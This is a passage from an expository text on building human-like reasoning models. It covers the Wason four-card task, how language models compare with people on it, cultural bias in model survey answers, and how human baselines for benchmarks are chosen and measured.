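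Suppose one card in ten has a vowel, and one in ten of the cards with consonants has an even number. If the rule holds, the A has an even number on its back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, the chance of an even number is 0.1. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so the overall chance is 0.55. Finding an even number raises the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Finding an odd number refutes the rule and leaves no uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, so turning the A gains 0.76 bits.

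The same calculation gives 0.16 bits for the 4, 0.05 for the 7 and 0 for the K. Of these three cards, people choose the 4 most often, then the 7, then the K. The 7 scores low because almost every card with an odd number has a consonant behind it whether or not the rule holds. Likewise, someone testing whether all ravens are black learns more from looking at ravens than at things that aren't black.

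A human-like model of this kind would keep track of how common things are. If half the cards have vowels and half the consonant cards have even numbers, the 7 rises to 0.31 bits, the same as the A, and the 4 falls to 0.02, so the model should choose A and 7. People made a similar switch in another experiment from 1970, which used 15 black and 15 white shapes and the claim that all the triangles were black. Every participant asked to see all 15 white shapes, any of which could have refuted the claim, and nobody asked for more than nine black ones.

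The calculation fits people's choices less well for Wason's own cards. About a fifth of letters are vowels and half of all numbers are even. With those figures, turning the 7 gains 0.11 bits of information and turning the 4 gains only 0.02, so a good investigator should prefer the 7. Oaksford and Chater answer that people assume by default that the things a rule mentions are rare, because in everyday rules about causes they usually are. Critics disputed both this assumption and the theory's standard of good reasoning. Evans and David Over denied that the theory describes correct inquiry, and Donald Laming argued that a proper analysis of the probabilities agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater defended the theory in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), and their later review, *Optimal data selection*, still concludes that some version of it explains the task best.

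### When the cards stand for something

Suppose the letters now record whether a guest at a club took wine (A if so, K if not), and the numbers record whether the guest paid for it (4 if so, 7 if not). The rule is that anyone who takes wine must pay for it. With rules like this one, most people in the classic experiments checked the equivalents of A and 7.

Psychologists first thought that concrete, familiar content made the logic easier. But Sperber and colleagues recount that familiar rules often didn't help if they merely described something, while unfamiliar and even abstract rules did help if they imposed an obligation. An obligation also changes the task from testing whether a statement is true to looking for offenders, since a guest who drinks without paying breaks the club's rule but doesn't make it false.

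Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, attributed the improvement to evolution. People who live by exchanging favours need to notice anyone who takes a benefit without giving what is owed in return, and natural selection could have produced a mental procedure that does only this. The sharpest test swaps the two halves of the rule, so that it becomes "if a guest pays, the guest may take wine". If people read this as a plain conditional, the logical choice is 4 and K, but if they look for cheats, they should still choose A and 7. Cosmides found that people given swapped rules did choose the possible cheats. On this account, a human-like model would have a separate cheat detector that ignores logical form, and would get no help from content that doesn't involve an exchange.

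Later experiments showed that the answer also depends on whose side people take. When participants imagine being a guest who might pay and get no wine, they choose 4 and K. Oaksford and Chater account for this with a model that subtracts 0.1 for turning a card and adds 5 for catching an offender. Averaged over many assumptions about how common drinking and paying are, the card of a guest who took wine is worth 1.20 and the card of a guest who didn't pay is worth 1.03, while each of the others loses 0.10. When people take the guest's side, the model instead adds the 5 for finding a guest who paid and got no wine.

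Kris Kirby's experiments from 1994 support this emphasis on consequences and odds. They used a rule that beer drinkers must be over 21, with cards for people aged 19, 12 and 4. All three are under age, but participants were less inclined to check the younger ones, who were unlikely to be drinking beer. Participants also turned fewer cards when told that they could be fired for bothering an innocent customer. A mechanism that only detects cheating would not explain either result.

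Sperber and colleagues instead explain the choices by how people understand what they hear. Listeners draw consequences from a sentence, starting with the easiest, and stop once they have enough to make the sentence worth saying. From the card rule, they may conclude that any vowel card will have an even number, and turn over the A. Or they may assume that cards with a vowel and an even number exist, and turn over the A and the 4. They think of the combination a rule forbids mainly when the rule is used to deny something. For example, if Peter suggests buying cheap champagne and Mary answers that if it's real champagne, it's expensive, Peter understands that there is no cheap champagne.

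This gave Sperber and colleagues a way to make the task easy on any subject. The forbidden combination should be easy to think of, the story should make it matter whether such cases exist, and someone in the story should have a natural reason to state the rule. In one of their problems, a sect leader is accused of having virgins artificially inseminated, and replies that if a woman in the sect has a child, she has had sex. Participants play a journalist who can uncover four medical records. The rule states a fact and involves no exchange, but the story makes virgin mothers the obvious thing to look for. Sperber and colleagues report that four experiments of this kind confirmed their prediction. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues later found in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (2001) that the same rule could lead people to either the usual mistake or the logical answer, whether they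 were testing its truth or looking for violations.

Sperber and colleagues conclude that the task was never a good test of logical reasoning. Participants have to list all the relevant evidence in advance, which people almost never do in ordinary life, but they don't have to judge the rule itself. If the A and the 7 each have an even chance of breaking the rule, someone who looks only at the A will judge the rule correctly three times out of four.

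The theories would lead a designer to build quite different models. Suppose a bookkeeper merely remarks that guests who took wine that night also paid. A matching model turns A and 4, the cards named in the remark. A cheat-detection model has no basis for choosing cards, because nobody has stated an obligation. A model based on Oaksford and Chater's theory needs data on how many guests drank and how many paid. A model based on the theory of Sperber and colleagues turns A and 7 if someone has just complained about freeloaders, and probably A and 4 otherwise. A model that reasons by considering possibilities also turns A and 7 if the complaint leads it to include the possibility of an unpaid glass of wine.

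In 2018, Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird used the results of 228 experiments to compare their new theory with 15 rivals. Their theory combines mental models with dual processes, so that people pick cards that fit the rule by intuition and look for counterexamples when they deliberate. They concluded that the data ruled out all but one of the rivals and fitted their own theory better than that one. Because they were testing their own theory, a comparison by its opponents would be more convincing.

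### Language models and the four cards

The first thorough comparison of people and language models on the task found similar scores but different mistakes. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new versions of the problem so that models could not have memorised the answers. They gave these to people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although for two models the advantage was only marginally significant.

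When people went wrong, they most often chose the equivalent of A and 4, but they also quite often chose both letters or both numbers. The models made these mistakes less often, but more often combined the K with one of the numbers. The comparison depended somewhat on how the models' answers were scored, and another scoring method brought some of their errors closer to people's.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that a single network gave biased answers in some contexts and logical ones in others, so this pattern does not require two separate systems. The models also had no built-in cheat detector. They might have picked up the effect by copying human mistakes in their training text, or because believable statements are more common in text and so easier to predict. If they copied it, Cosmides could still be right about how it arose in people.

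Models soon became much better at the task. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (2023) found that early models did worse than people and gained less from social rules. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 80 rules that stated obligations or prohibitions and 80 that described something. All nine did better on obligations and prohibitions, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons in writing before it answers, got all of the obligations and prohibitions right and 70% of the descriptive rules. Fewer than 10% of people solve the original task, so gpt-oss-120b shared people's sensitivity to content but was far more accurate.

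Google's Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, was the most human-like by accuracy alone, getting 12.5% of the descriptive rules right, but its mistakes differed from people's. If a rule begins with "if there is not a vowel", for example, a card with a vowel is irrelevant, but Gemma turned the equivalent card 87.5% of the time. People usually cope with a "not" in the first half of a rule and show matching bias mainly in the second half. Of the four models that reason in writing, three showed almost no matching bias on obligations and prohibitions, while OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b still showed it clearly. On descriptive rules, when any of the four turned a wrong card, it tended to be one the rule did not mention, whereas people's wrong choices tend to be cards the rule mentions.

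Other tests of bias also find that newer models don't simply repeat human errors. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared models that reason before answering with similar models that don't, on 30 problems known to mislead people. The reasoning models were no less biased, but every model's average shift was in the opposite direction to the human bias, except in anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probability judgements almost perfectly followed the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to one. GPT-5 also made a narrower range of errors than people did on the same questions.

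Training models to get right answers therefore doesn't make them reason like people, and may remove similarities they once had. A developer who wanted a model to show the human pattern on the four-card task would have to aim for it, and again decide which theory of the pattern to build in.

### Different processes, same behaviour

John Anderson, who developed the ACT-R architecture, argued in *Arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1978) that behaviour alone often cannot show which theory is right. Psychologists then disagreed about whether people imagine objects in something like pictures or in something like sentences. In an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object. They took longer the further one object was rotated from the other, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed.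 But a program that stored the object as a list of statements about where each part is, and updated the list in small steps, would also take longer for larger angles.

Anderson showed how to construct such an alternative in general. Suppose a theory stores information in one form and transforms it by a process T. Choose any other form that preserves the same distinctions, and call the translation into it f. The new theory translates the information back, applies T and translates the result again:

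T′ = f T f⁻¹,

where the steps run from right to left. The two theories then give the same output for every input. If their steps can also take the same time, no experiment on behaviour can tell them apart.

Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth replied in 1979 that the second theory might need extra time for its translations, and that it works only by copying the first. Anderson accepted that simplicity and evidence from the brain could help researchers choose between the theories. The argument is also compatible with the successes of ordinary experiments. For example, Marr and Poggio could rule out one procedure for depth perception because they had specified it in detail and did not keep adjusting it to fit the data. The danger is greatest when theorists can change both the form of the information and the process that works on it.

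In the four-card task, for example, people may choose A and 4 because the rule mentions a vowel and an even number, because they imagine only that combination, because they infer that such cards exist, or because those cards are the most informative. If a model chooses A and 4, that choice does not show which of these explanations, if any, applies to the model.

Accurate predictions are weaker evidence of how people reason when they come from a very flexible model. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments. No serious theory of memory would allow people to remember long lists better than short ones. They argue that Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one, so its success in predicting people's behavior doesn't reveal how people think.

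Anderson's own solution, in a 1990 book, was to ask what problem people face in their environment and how best to solve it, then predict behaviour from that. Oaksford and Chater followed this method, so their theory is about Marr's computational level. They say that behaviour can be rational in their sense even if logical rules play no part in producing it. Someone could build a model that weighed the information in each card as they describe and still not know whether people make such calculations.

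### Stated reasons and actual causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviews evidence that people often can't say what caused their own judgements. A model built to follow the steps people report might therefore not reason as they do. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair furthest to the right over the one furthest to the left by almost four to one, but explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour largely with common theories about why anyone would behave that way, which a bystander could apply equally well.

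Wason and Evans had found much the same with the four cards. In *Dual Processes in Reasoning?* (1975), they asked people to write down why they chose each card. Given the rule with a "not" in it, people chose A and 4 and explained that these cards could prove the rule false. Given the ordinary rule, the same people usually still chose A and 4, but explained that these cards could prove it true. If the reasons had caused the choices, someone who understood falsification on one problem should have used it on the next. Wason and Evans concluded that people were probably making up reasons for choices they had already made.

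A model trained on these explanations would learn to write about proof and falsification. It might reproduce what people write very well while missing what made them choose their cards. A program that picked whichever cards the rule mentioned, without giving any reasons, could be closer to the human process. Models can also give correct answers with faulty explanations. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Google's Bard gave correct answers with illogical reasoning in 39% of its responses to mathematical problems, and correct answers with logical reasoning in only 20%.

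Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but are much less reliable when they explain afterwards why they did something. Someone adding two long numbers aloud, for example, can say "carry the one" at the moment of carrying it. Their argument supports the method Newell and Simon used to test their General Problem Solver. It gives less support to self-reports on the selection task, where most of these accounts hold that the decisive step is fast and unconscious.

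### How people reason and how they think they should

People may also accept standards that they don't follow. In 1969 Wason tried to teach participants the right answer by asking what could be on the back of each card and getting them to agree that a card equivalent to one with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. Finally, he turned over the equivalent of the 7 and showed them a vowel. Even then, only 42% chose the logical pair. A model that copied these people's behaviour would repeat a mistake that it would avoid by copying the standard they had just accepted.

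Which of the two is more human-like depends partly on what counts as a mistake, and psychologists have argued about that for decades. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded the heuristics and biases research programme, held that people judge by rules of thumb, which usually work but lead to systematic departures from logic and probability. Their best-known example describes Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been active in campaigns for social justice. In a 1983 paper, 85% of participants in one version thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

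Gerd Gigerenzer replied that such tests judge people by the wrong standard. He argued that how good a rule of thumb is depends on where people use it, an idea he calls ecological rationality. Far fewer people make the mistake about Linda when they estimate how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996 that they had reported this improvement themselves, and that the mistake still appears when separate groups judge the two descriptions.

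Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend a third position, resource rationality. They ask what strategy would be best for a mind with limited time and computing power. In their account of anchoring, people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it until the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the effort, which leaves the final estimate slightly off.

Each position suggests a different design. On the first, a developer can specify the correct method and then add the known biases or deliberately leave them out. Gigerenzer's view calls for simple rules of thumb and for test questions in the form people meet in daily life. A resource-rational model would start from the best method and be penalized for each step of thinking. It should become more accurate when given more time, and Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in people on the four-card task. Their participants did no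 better than chance overall, but the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules. Slower people may also be more careful or more able.

### Which findings hold up

Any of these designs would rely on published psychology, much of which has failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on 100 attempts to replicate studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were on average half as large. The replication rate was 50% in cognitive psychology, which covers most research on reasoning, and 25% in social psychology.

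Critics led by Daniel Gilbert objected that some of the replications had changed the procedure or the kind of people tested. Many Labs 2, published in 2018, addressed part of this objection by having original authors and other experts review its procedures and by testing more than 15,000 people in dozens of places. It found a significant effect in the original direction for only 15 of the 28 findings it tested.

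A developer who wants a model to be human-like can easily copy an effect that doesn't exist in people. For years psychologists believed that self-control draws on a store of energy that runs down with use, and a developer might reasonably have built such a store into a model. In 2016, a joint test by 23 laboratories on more than 2,000 people found an effect close to zero.

### A target without a final theory

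Some researchers reply that developers don't need to wait for a complete theory, because many effects are well established. In 2018, Rolf Zwaan and colleagues repeated nine well-known cognitive psychology experiments, on topics such as memory and attention, and replicated the results of all nine. The main results on the selection task have also held up for decades. A developer could list such effects and require a human-like model to show all of them, however it works internally.

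For the four cards, the list might begin with people choosing A most often, followed by 4, 7 and K. Adding "not" to the second half of the rule should leave most people's choices unchanged. When the rule states an obligation, people should look for offenders, even if the two halves of the rule are swapped. They should also check a card less often when it is unlikely to reveal an offence. Oaksford and Chater found across eight experiments that people who turned the A were more likely to turn the 4 and less likely to turn the 7.

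Such a list is demanding enough to be useful. gpt-oss-120b would not meet it because it is too logical, and Gemma 3 4B would not because it has trouble with a different "not" from the one people find hard. A matching program that ignored content would also fall short. Anyone who wants a model to predict answers to the same kinds of question could already use this list as a target.

Even the reliable effects are more certain in direction than in size. In the classic experiments, a majority of people solved the task when the rule was an obligation. But most of Lampinen and colleagues' participants did no better than chance even with realistic rules, and a bonus for correct answers didn't significantly help. Anyone setting a target therefore has to specify how large each effect should be, for which people and in which form of the task, and the sizes differ between populations.

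Choosing which effects to include also takes some theory. Cosmides would put the wine rule at the centre of the list because she thinks it shows a specialised ability. Sperber and colleagues would treat obligations as a separate task and add their story of the sect. Someone who thinks the 4 is a sensible choice would want a model to keep choosing it, while someone who thinks it is a plain error may be glad if the model avoids it.

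The greatest difficulty comes with content that nobody has tested. Suppose an auditor uses a model to predict which invoices human clerks would check, in a firm where most invoices go unpaid for months and nobody suspects fraud. Models based on matching words, weighing information or looking for cheats could all reproduce the established effects and still make different predictions about this case. The auditor would have to trust one of the theories or watch the clerks.

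## Choosing the people a model is compared with

Researchers who compare a model with "humans" have to choose which people to study, because the word covers everyone from schoolchildren to professional accountants. The choice is clear when the goal concerns a particular group, as when an auditor wants to predict which invoices a firm's clerks will check. Otherwise, the selection can determine the result, because a model giving the same answers may resemble one group but not another, or do better than one and worse than the other.

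A model can be compared with even a single group of people in several ways. Suppose a hundred adults each do ten large sums in their heads and get seven right. Their mistakes are spread across the sums, so the most common answer to each sum is correct. The average person scores 70%, while the group's most common answers score 100%, higher than any individual. A model that gets nine sums right does better than the average person but worse than the group's most common answers.

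A researcher could also keep the full response distribution, which is every answer people gave, including the wrong totals, and the share of people who gave each one. To match it, a model has to make the same errors as people, and make them as often. The researcher could instead compare the model with a trained expert, such as a bookkeeper, or with the best human calculator on record. How good that record is depends on how many people have tried, since the best of a million people will usually beat the best of ten.

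The right comparison group depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to replace survey respondents needs to compare the model with the full range of human answers. A firm considering handing its accounts to software should compare it with a bookkeeper, and a claim that a machine has surpassed everyone requires a comparison with the best human. The average person is a natural standard for everyday abilities, but someone still has to choose which population to average over.

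### Better than the public, worse than the experts

ForecastBench is a test in which language models and people estimate how likely various future events are, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month's time. The basic measure of accuracy is

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

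Whether GPT-4.5 forecasts above or below human level depends on which people it is compared with. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101 after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions (lower is better). That was better than the median forecast of ordinary members of the public but worse than the 0.081 of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

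Both human scores were for the median of many people's forecasts rather than for any one person's, and the median tends to beat a typical member of the group. If one person says 90%, another says 50% and the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.25 (lower is better), or 0.13 on average. Their median forecast, 70%, scores 0.09.

GPT-4.5's score also depended partly on human forecasts. For half of the questions, the prompt included a recent forecast from a prediction platform, where many people bet on events or estimate their chances. GPT-4.5 mostly copied these forecasts. Its own had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 out of 122 were identical.

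The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable every year.

### The people psychologists study

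Much of what psychologists know about people comes from studying a small part of humanity. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, call this group WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries that have 12% of the world's population, and 68% were American. In one leading journal, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of students taking psychology courses.

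The choice of comparison group matters because people in different societies respond differently. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Players in industrialized countries typically offer 40% to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. In some small-scale societies of foragers and farmers, people made low offers and nobody refused them. In almost half of the small-scale societies studied, people also became more willing to refuse as offers grew too generous, which researchers have not seen in undergraduates. A model that always offered half would be human-like by the standards of American students but not by those of many other people.

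Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that psychologists recruit too narrowly, but suggest that players in different places may understand the game differently. One player might see the money as a windfall to share, and another as a gift it would be rude to refuse. If so, a developer would need to model one way of reasoning and several ways of reading the situation, rather than a different way of reasoning for each society.

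Groups also differ on some tasks that don't involve money or manners. In one experiment, participants saw an arrow that pointed to their right, which was north. They then turned around to a second table with two arrows and chose the one that matched. Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed to their right, which was now south. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language that favours compass directions over left and right, chose the one that pointed north. Psychologists dispute how far language causes the difference. Both answers are reasonable, so a model's choice can match what is typical of only one of the groups.

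Some of this evidence has since been challenged. Henrich and colleagues prominently cited the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw almost no illusion. The usual explanation was that people who grow up among square-cornered rooms learn to read such fins as corners. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, challenge the idea that culture produces the illusion. *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, in Scientific American, reports that the illusion also works with curved lines and with dots in place of lines. This weakens the explanation more than it weakens the evidence for a difference between the groups, and researchers still disagree about how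 much culture shapes vision.

Henrich and colleagues expect that people everywhere have a great deal in common, but they argue that nobody can tell from such narrow samples which findings are universal. Replication alone doesn't solve this problem. If forty laboratories find an effect in American students, a developer can be confident that it exists in that group but still doesn't know whether it exists in others.

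### Whose answers language models resemble

Language models learn from text, and some populations write far more of it than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each. They compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries, on subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. For each country, they calculated how closely GPT's average answers tracked those of people, then checked whether this similarity depended on the country's cultural distance from the United States.

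The similarity between GPT's answers and people's answers fell as cultural distance increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries for which distance data were available. Cultural distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation in similarity between countries (the squared correlation is 0.49). GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

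The pattern also appeared in a test of how people group things. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", someone can pair hair with beard because both are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo because one is used on the other. WEIRD people favour the first kind of pairing more than others do. GPT did too, and came closest to people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When Atari and colleagues asked it to complete "I am…" as an average person might, it mostly listed personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, and rarely mentioned family ties or social roles.

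GPT's answers could be closer to Americans' than to any other country's and still not be very close. On some statistical dimensions of the survey, GPT was an outlier among all the countries. Atari and colleagues think the training text most likely caused the Western slant, but they did not test this. They also note that companies train models to avoid offensive answers, which may make the models less like any real population.

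Newer models work in many languages but still have the slant. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with surveys from many countries. The model's judgements changed with the language of the question, but they still matched survey answers from WEIRD countries best. Researchers therefore can't assume that asking a question in Arabic or Hindi will produce the opinions of people who speak that language.

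### Differences within and between groups

A model can match a country's average answer even when its answers vary too little, as ChatGPT's simulated Americans did in Bisbee and colleagues' study. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), researchers drew 200 answers from each model to each of a series of short descriptions. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions also gave answers that varied less than people's. Models with only pre-training varied more, but gave many more unusable answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models "flatten" identity groups, making their members seem more alike than they are.

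In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models a person's demographic details, such as age, education and politics, and asked them to answer survey questions as that person. The details predicted the models' answers far better than they predict real people's answers. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers.

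Chen and colleagues present this as the reverse of flattening, but a model can do both. The share of variation that a group explains is

share = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

For real Americans and their banks, the variance between groups and the variance within them are in the proportion 1.5 to 98.5. If a model made the gaps between groups four times as wide, the variance between groups would grow sixteenfold, to 24, and its share of the total would be 24/122.5, or about 20%. To reach 67%, the model would have to widen the gaps further or make the people within each group answer more alike.

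These errors can mislead anyone who uses simulated people to make decisions. When Chen and colleagues used the models to choose which group to target, the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too wide and picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. More capable models were no better. None of the models predicted individual answers better than the best simple statistical method, and on questions about values around the world they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The models were given only a person's demographic details, so these results don't show how well a model would do with a two-hour interview, which Park and colleagues used.

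*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that better predictions of individuals can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question, and the model cannot tell which people would. If it always says yes, it is right for 60% of the people but shows no disagreement. If it says yes at random 60% of the time, it reproduces the group's disagreement but is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who rewards a model for matching individuals will therefore push it towards the majority answer.

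### When people disagree with the answer key

Many benchmarks score models against an answer key, which gives the one answer to each question that counts as correct, instead of comparing them with people directly. Ying and colleagues tested how well the keys of nine benchmarks matched people's judgements. They took 30 questions from each benchmark and recruited 117 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants gave each judgement on a slider from 0 to 100 and their confidence in it on a second slider.

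Ying and colleagues counted a participant as agreeing with the answer key if they put the slider on the same side of the midpoint as the key's answer, or if they rated the key's option above the others. Participants agreed with the key 69.7% of the time, averaged over the nine benchmarks.

| What participants judged | Agreement with the key | Expected from guessing | Average ratings per question |
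|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a remark is supportive | 45% | 33% | 11 |
| Ambiguous social stories | 53% | 25% | 4 |
| Everyday social situations | 68% | 33% | 6 |
| Whether an act is morally permissible | 72% | 50% | 11 |
| Irony | 73% | 50% | 9 |
| Imaginary worlds with unusual rules | 73% | 50% | 7 |
| Dark humour | 73% | 50% | 22 |
| What characters in a story believe and do | 82% | 50% | 9 or 10 |
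| Simple ethical questions | 88% | 33–50% | 10 |

People's 45% on supportive remarks is poor, but better than chance. Ying and colleagues sorted these answers into three categories (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so a random guess would match the key about a third of the time. They describe the 45% as below chance because they assume that guessing would give 50%. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," is labeled unsupportive in the key, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

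An average agreement of 69.7% is consistent with no wrong keys or with many. If 70% of people agreed with the key on every question, the key would always match the majority. If everyone agreed with it on 70% of the questions and nobody did on the rest, it would be wrong about people on almost a third of the questions. The answers included both disagreement among participants and clear conflicts with the key. "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic according to the key, but participants were divided between the two ends of the scale. Another question asked why Jan, who was scared of robbers, had searched the house. Most participants found all three answers likely (to be safe, to be secure, and out of fear of criminals), but only the last is correct according to the key.

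The second slider helped to separate mild judgements from unsure ones. Participants were often very confident that a remark belonged near the middle of the scale, since someone can be certain that a remark is only slightly supportive. Averaging different people's answers can also suggest great uncertainty where there is little. When a photograph of a dress spread online in 2015, almost everyone was sure of its colours, but some people saw blue and black and others saw white and gold.

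The study is more useful for identifying doubtful answer keys than for replacing them. Four ratings of an ambiguous story are far too few to establish how people's opinions are divided, and people who sign up for paid online studies may not be representative of other groups.

### Questions with and without a correct answer

When a question has no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny, an answer key with only one answer per question marks differences of opinion as errors. A test that uses the full range of people's answers still has to state whose answers they are. If Danes and Nigerians laugh at different jokes, a model can match both groups only if it is told which one to represent.

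The range of answers shows what people think, which may not be what a model that gives advice should say. Some disagreement is also not worth reproducing. Ying and colleagues point out that people may disagree because a situation is ambiguous or because the question is badly worded. A model trained to copy disagreement caused by bad wording would learn a flaw in the questionnaire.

A sum has the same correct answer however many adults get it wrong. Some of the nine benchmarks include questions closer to arithmetic than to humour. For example, a story about what a character saw may determine what the character believes. If a participant disagrees with the answer key on such a question, careless reading is a more likely explanation than a legitimate difference of opinion. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide for each question whether people's answers are the standard or only a measure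 of how well people do.

### How researchers test the human side

After choosing a population, researchers still have to measure it properly. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group on the same test as a model. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation and used it to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable claims that a model is "super-human".

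*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without these details, readers can't tell how carefully the original researchers worked.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They showed people 960 images, each with a question and two possible answers. When participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

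In one of the tests, V\*, people have to find small details in large pictures. The published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached 60.6% without a time limit. Their screens showed each picture at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. A model that scores 80% on V\* would do better than those participants but worse than the people in the original study. Human scores also depend on the number of answer options. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options to some of the tests, giving up to five choices, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

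Researchers also have to decide how hard participants should try. Ying and colleagues paid $15 an hour, and Lampinen and colleagues offered a bonus for correct answers. Kang and colleagues included eight attention checks and excluded anyone who failed more than two. Excluding inattentive participants is sensible, but it means the model is compared with people who pay attention rather than people in general. A company that wants to know how its customers will read a form should probably keep the inattentive participants.

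Instructions can favour either people or models. Someone who sees a strange task once, with no practice, may do badly because they misunderstood it, while a model's developer may have tried many prompts to find one that works. A fair comparison gives people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and comparable help in understanding the task.

Reporting standards can make these choices visible, which makes a poor baseline easier to recognise but doesn't improve it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Under this standard, developers should describe who the human participants were, how they were recruited, how well they performed, how researchers elicited that performance, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should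 explain why and offer another comparison.

### Participants who use AI

A participant who is at home with a browser open can paste the questions into a chatbot. The researcher may then be comparing one language model with another while believing that one of them is a person. Suppose that 60% of unaided people would choose answer A, and that the model being tested always chooses it. If 30% of participants copy their answers from that model, or from one that answers the same way, the measured share will be

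0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 100% = 72%.

If 30% of participants copy the model's answers, a 40-point gap between people and the model shrinks to 28 points, although neither has changed. In general, the gap shrinks by the share of participants who copy. Copying makes the model look more human-like, and if the model is more accurate than people, it also raises the human baseline.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing people in person, as Kang and colleagues did with 20 of their participants, or by using tasks that are hard to hand over, such as responding to an image that disappears after 80 milliseconds. Long written questions that people answer at their own pace are much harder to protect.

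A study participant who uses AI isn't always cheating. An accountant who works with a language model all day may behave most typically when the model is available, and Bastani and colleagues expect that superforecasters could improve their forecasts by using one. Researchers can reasonably study people with their usual tools to learn what AI adds to a workplace, but they need people without those tools to learn how the human mind works. In both cases, the study's report should say which tools participants were allowed to use.

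### People who see themselves as language models

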